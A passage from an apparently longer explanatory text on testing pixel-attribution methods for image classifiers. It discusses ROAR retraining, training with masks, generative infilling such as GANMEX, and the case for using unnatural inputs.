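Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The test evaluates maps of pixel importance by training new networks on images with missing pixels, so that such images are no longer unusual to them.

1. Use a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
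2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means that the method found more useful pixels.

A test with randomly chosen pixels showed the need for retraining. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. After researchers replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.5%, so the images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

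Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random rankings at every level of removal and on all three image collections. SmoothGrad was no better. Two of its variants did far better than random. One squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Squaring the gradients without using noisy copies helped only a little.

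The test takes a lot of computing. Sara Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. Jain and colleagues needed about 80 hours of graphics-processor time (20 hours on four processors) to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that speed, the 900 ImageNet networks alone would take 72,000 hours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used only CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, because of the computing required. With three of the methods it tested, including integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

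### What retraining measures

A new network can make up for the missing pixels by relying on others, as with the duplicate inputs in the earlier example. ROAR therefore measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information for the task, more than it measures how the original network worked. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction.

An artificial dataset that Sara Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining also shows this limitation. Each example had 16 inputs:

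$$x=\frac{z}{10}\,a+\eta\,d+\frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

The task was to tell whether the signal $z$ was positive. All 16 inputs contained the shared noise $\eta$, but only the first four contained the signal, because the vector $a$ was zero for the rest. The researchers deliberately used the worst possible ranking, removing the 12 inputs without the signal first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

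They treat the early fall as an error caused by not retraining. But a least-squares model normally gives those 12 inputs nonzero weights because they help it subtract the shared noise, as the noise-only voxel does in Haufe and colleagues' example, so removing them did damage the original model. A retrained model could cancel the noise using only the first four inputs. Retraining therefore correctly showed where the signal was but was misleading about which inputs the original model used.

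Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network isn't the one that produced the map. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply when accuracy stays high.

The test also seems to favour blurry maps. A new network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, so scattered removals do less damage than removing a whole region. The two successful variants tended to remove whole objects. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing one method's maps brought its score close to those of the best methods. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. It also lists many studies that have used ROAR, the latest from 2025, so the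 test is still in use despite its problems.

### Training with masks from the start

Jain and colleagues reduced the computation needed for retraining by training one new ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out, instead of training new networks for every saliency method. Many more patches could be removed before the new network's predictions changed. Deletion tests could now distinguish LIME explanations of those predictions from random ones.

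Training with masks takes one run, about 80 hours of processor time, and the resulting network can be used for any number of masks. This suits someone who is about to train a network anyway and plans to use the version trained with masks. It doesn't explain an existing network, because the training may also change which parts of an image a network relies on. It hardly changed how the transformer responded to missing tokens, so Jain and colleagues consider it unnecessary for that model.

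### Filling the gap with something plausible

Another option is to leave the network alone and make the altered image more realistic. A generative model, which learns to produce images like those in its training data, can fill the gap. Since there are usually many plausible fillings, one can average the network's output over several of them:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}f\bigl(x_{\text{visible}},\,\tilde x^{(m)}\bigr),\qquad \tilde x^{(m)}\sim q\bigl(\,\cdot\mid x_{\text{visible}}\bigr)$$

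Here $q$ is the generative model's distribution of fillings, given the visible part of the image. This method is the image version of replacing an input with plausible values. It requires training the generative model, then running both models $M$ times for each region.

To explain why a network chose one class over another, *GANMEX* uses a generative network to make a realistic counterpart of the image in the other class, which then serves as the replacement. In a version of ROAR with a separate classifier for each pair of classes, occlusion with these replacements had the best score overall. This is encouraging, but a ROAR score reflects the information in the images more than the behavior of the original network.

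Filling a gap with a generative model also brings in that model's assumptions. If the model nearly always draws a dog's face above a dog's body, it will replace a covered face with another face, and the classifier's answer may hardly change even if it depends completely on faces. If the model sometimes adds a ball, the map will partly reflect the ball's effect on the classifier.

The example with two nearly equal inputs shows that this can happen even when the second model is perfect. The network with $c=0$ uses only $x_1$. Shuffling $x_1$ gives it a score of 2, but replacing $x_1$ with a plausible value, given $x_2$, gives it a score of only 0.005, because $x_2$ almost determines $x_1$. The replacement is realistic, but the low score obscures the network's complete dependence on $x_1$.

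### The case for unnatural inputs

Unnatural inputs are a legitimate way to learn what function a network computes, because the function has a value for every input. In the example with two inputs, shuffling $x_2$ correctly shows that the network with $c=1$ depends on $x_2$ and the one with $c=0$ doesn't, which real examples could hardly reveal. An engineer would need to know this difference to predict what happens if the sensor for $x_2$ fails.

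The same reply applies to the rankings that Hooker and Mentch call misleading. Their formula describes the data, but shuffling may have correctly described what the networks had learned. Similarly, ResNet-50 does tend to classify photographs covered in black squares as crosswords or mazes, which is useful to know for anyone whose camera might produce damaged images.

This defence doesn't cover every conclusion that people draw from such tests. It is a fact about the network that the probability fell when a grey square covered the dog's face, but concluding that the network recognised the photograph by the face also assumes that the square only hid the face. An investigator can test that assumption by covering equally large parts of the background with the same square. If the probability falls just as much, the square itself is probably responsible. Trying other colours is a weaker check,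 because black, grey and random patches can all cause similar errors.
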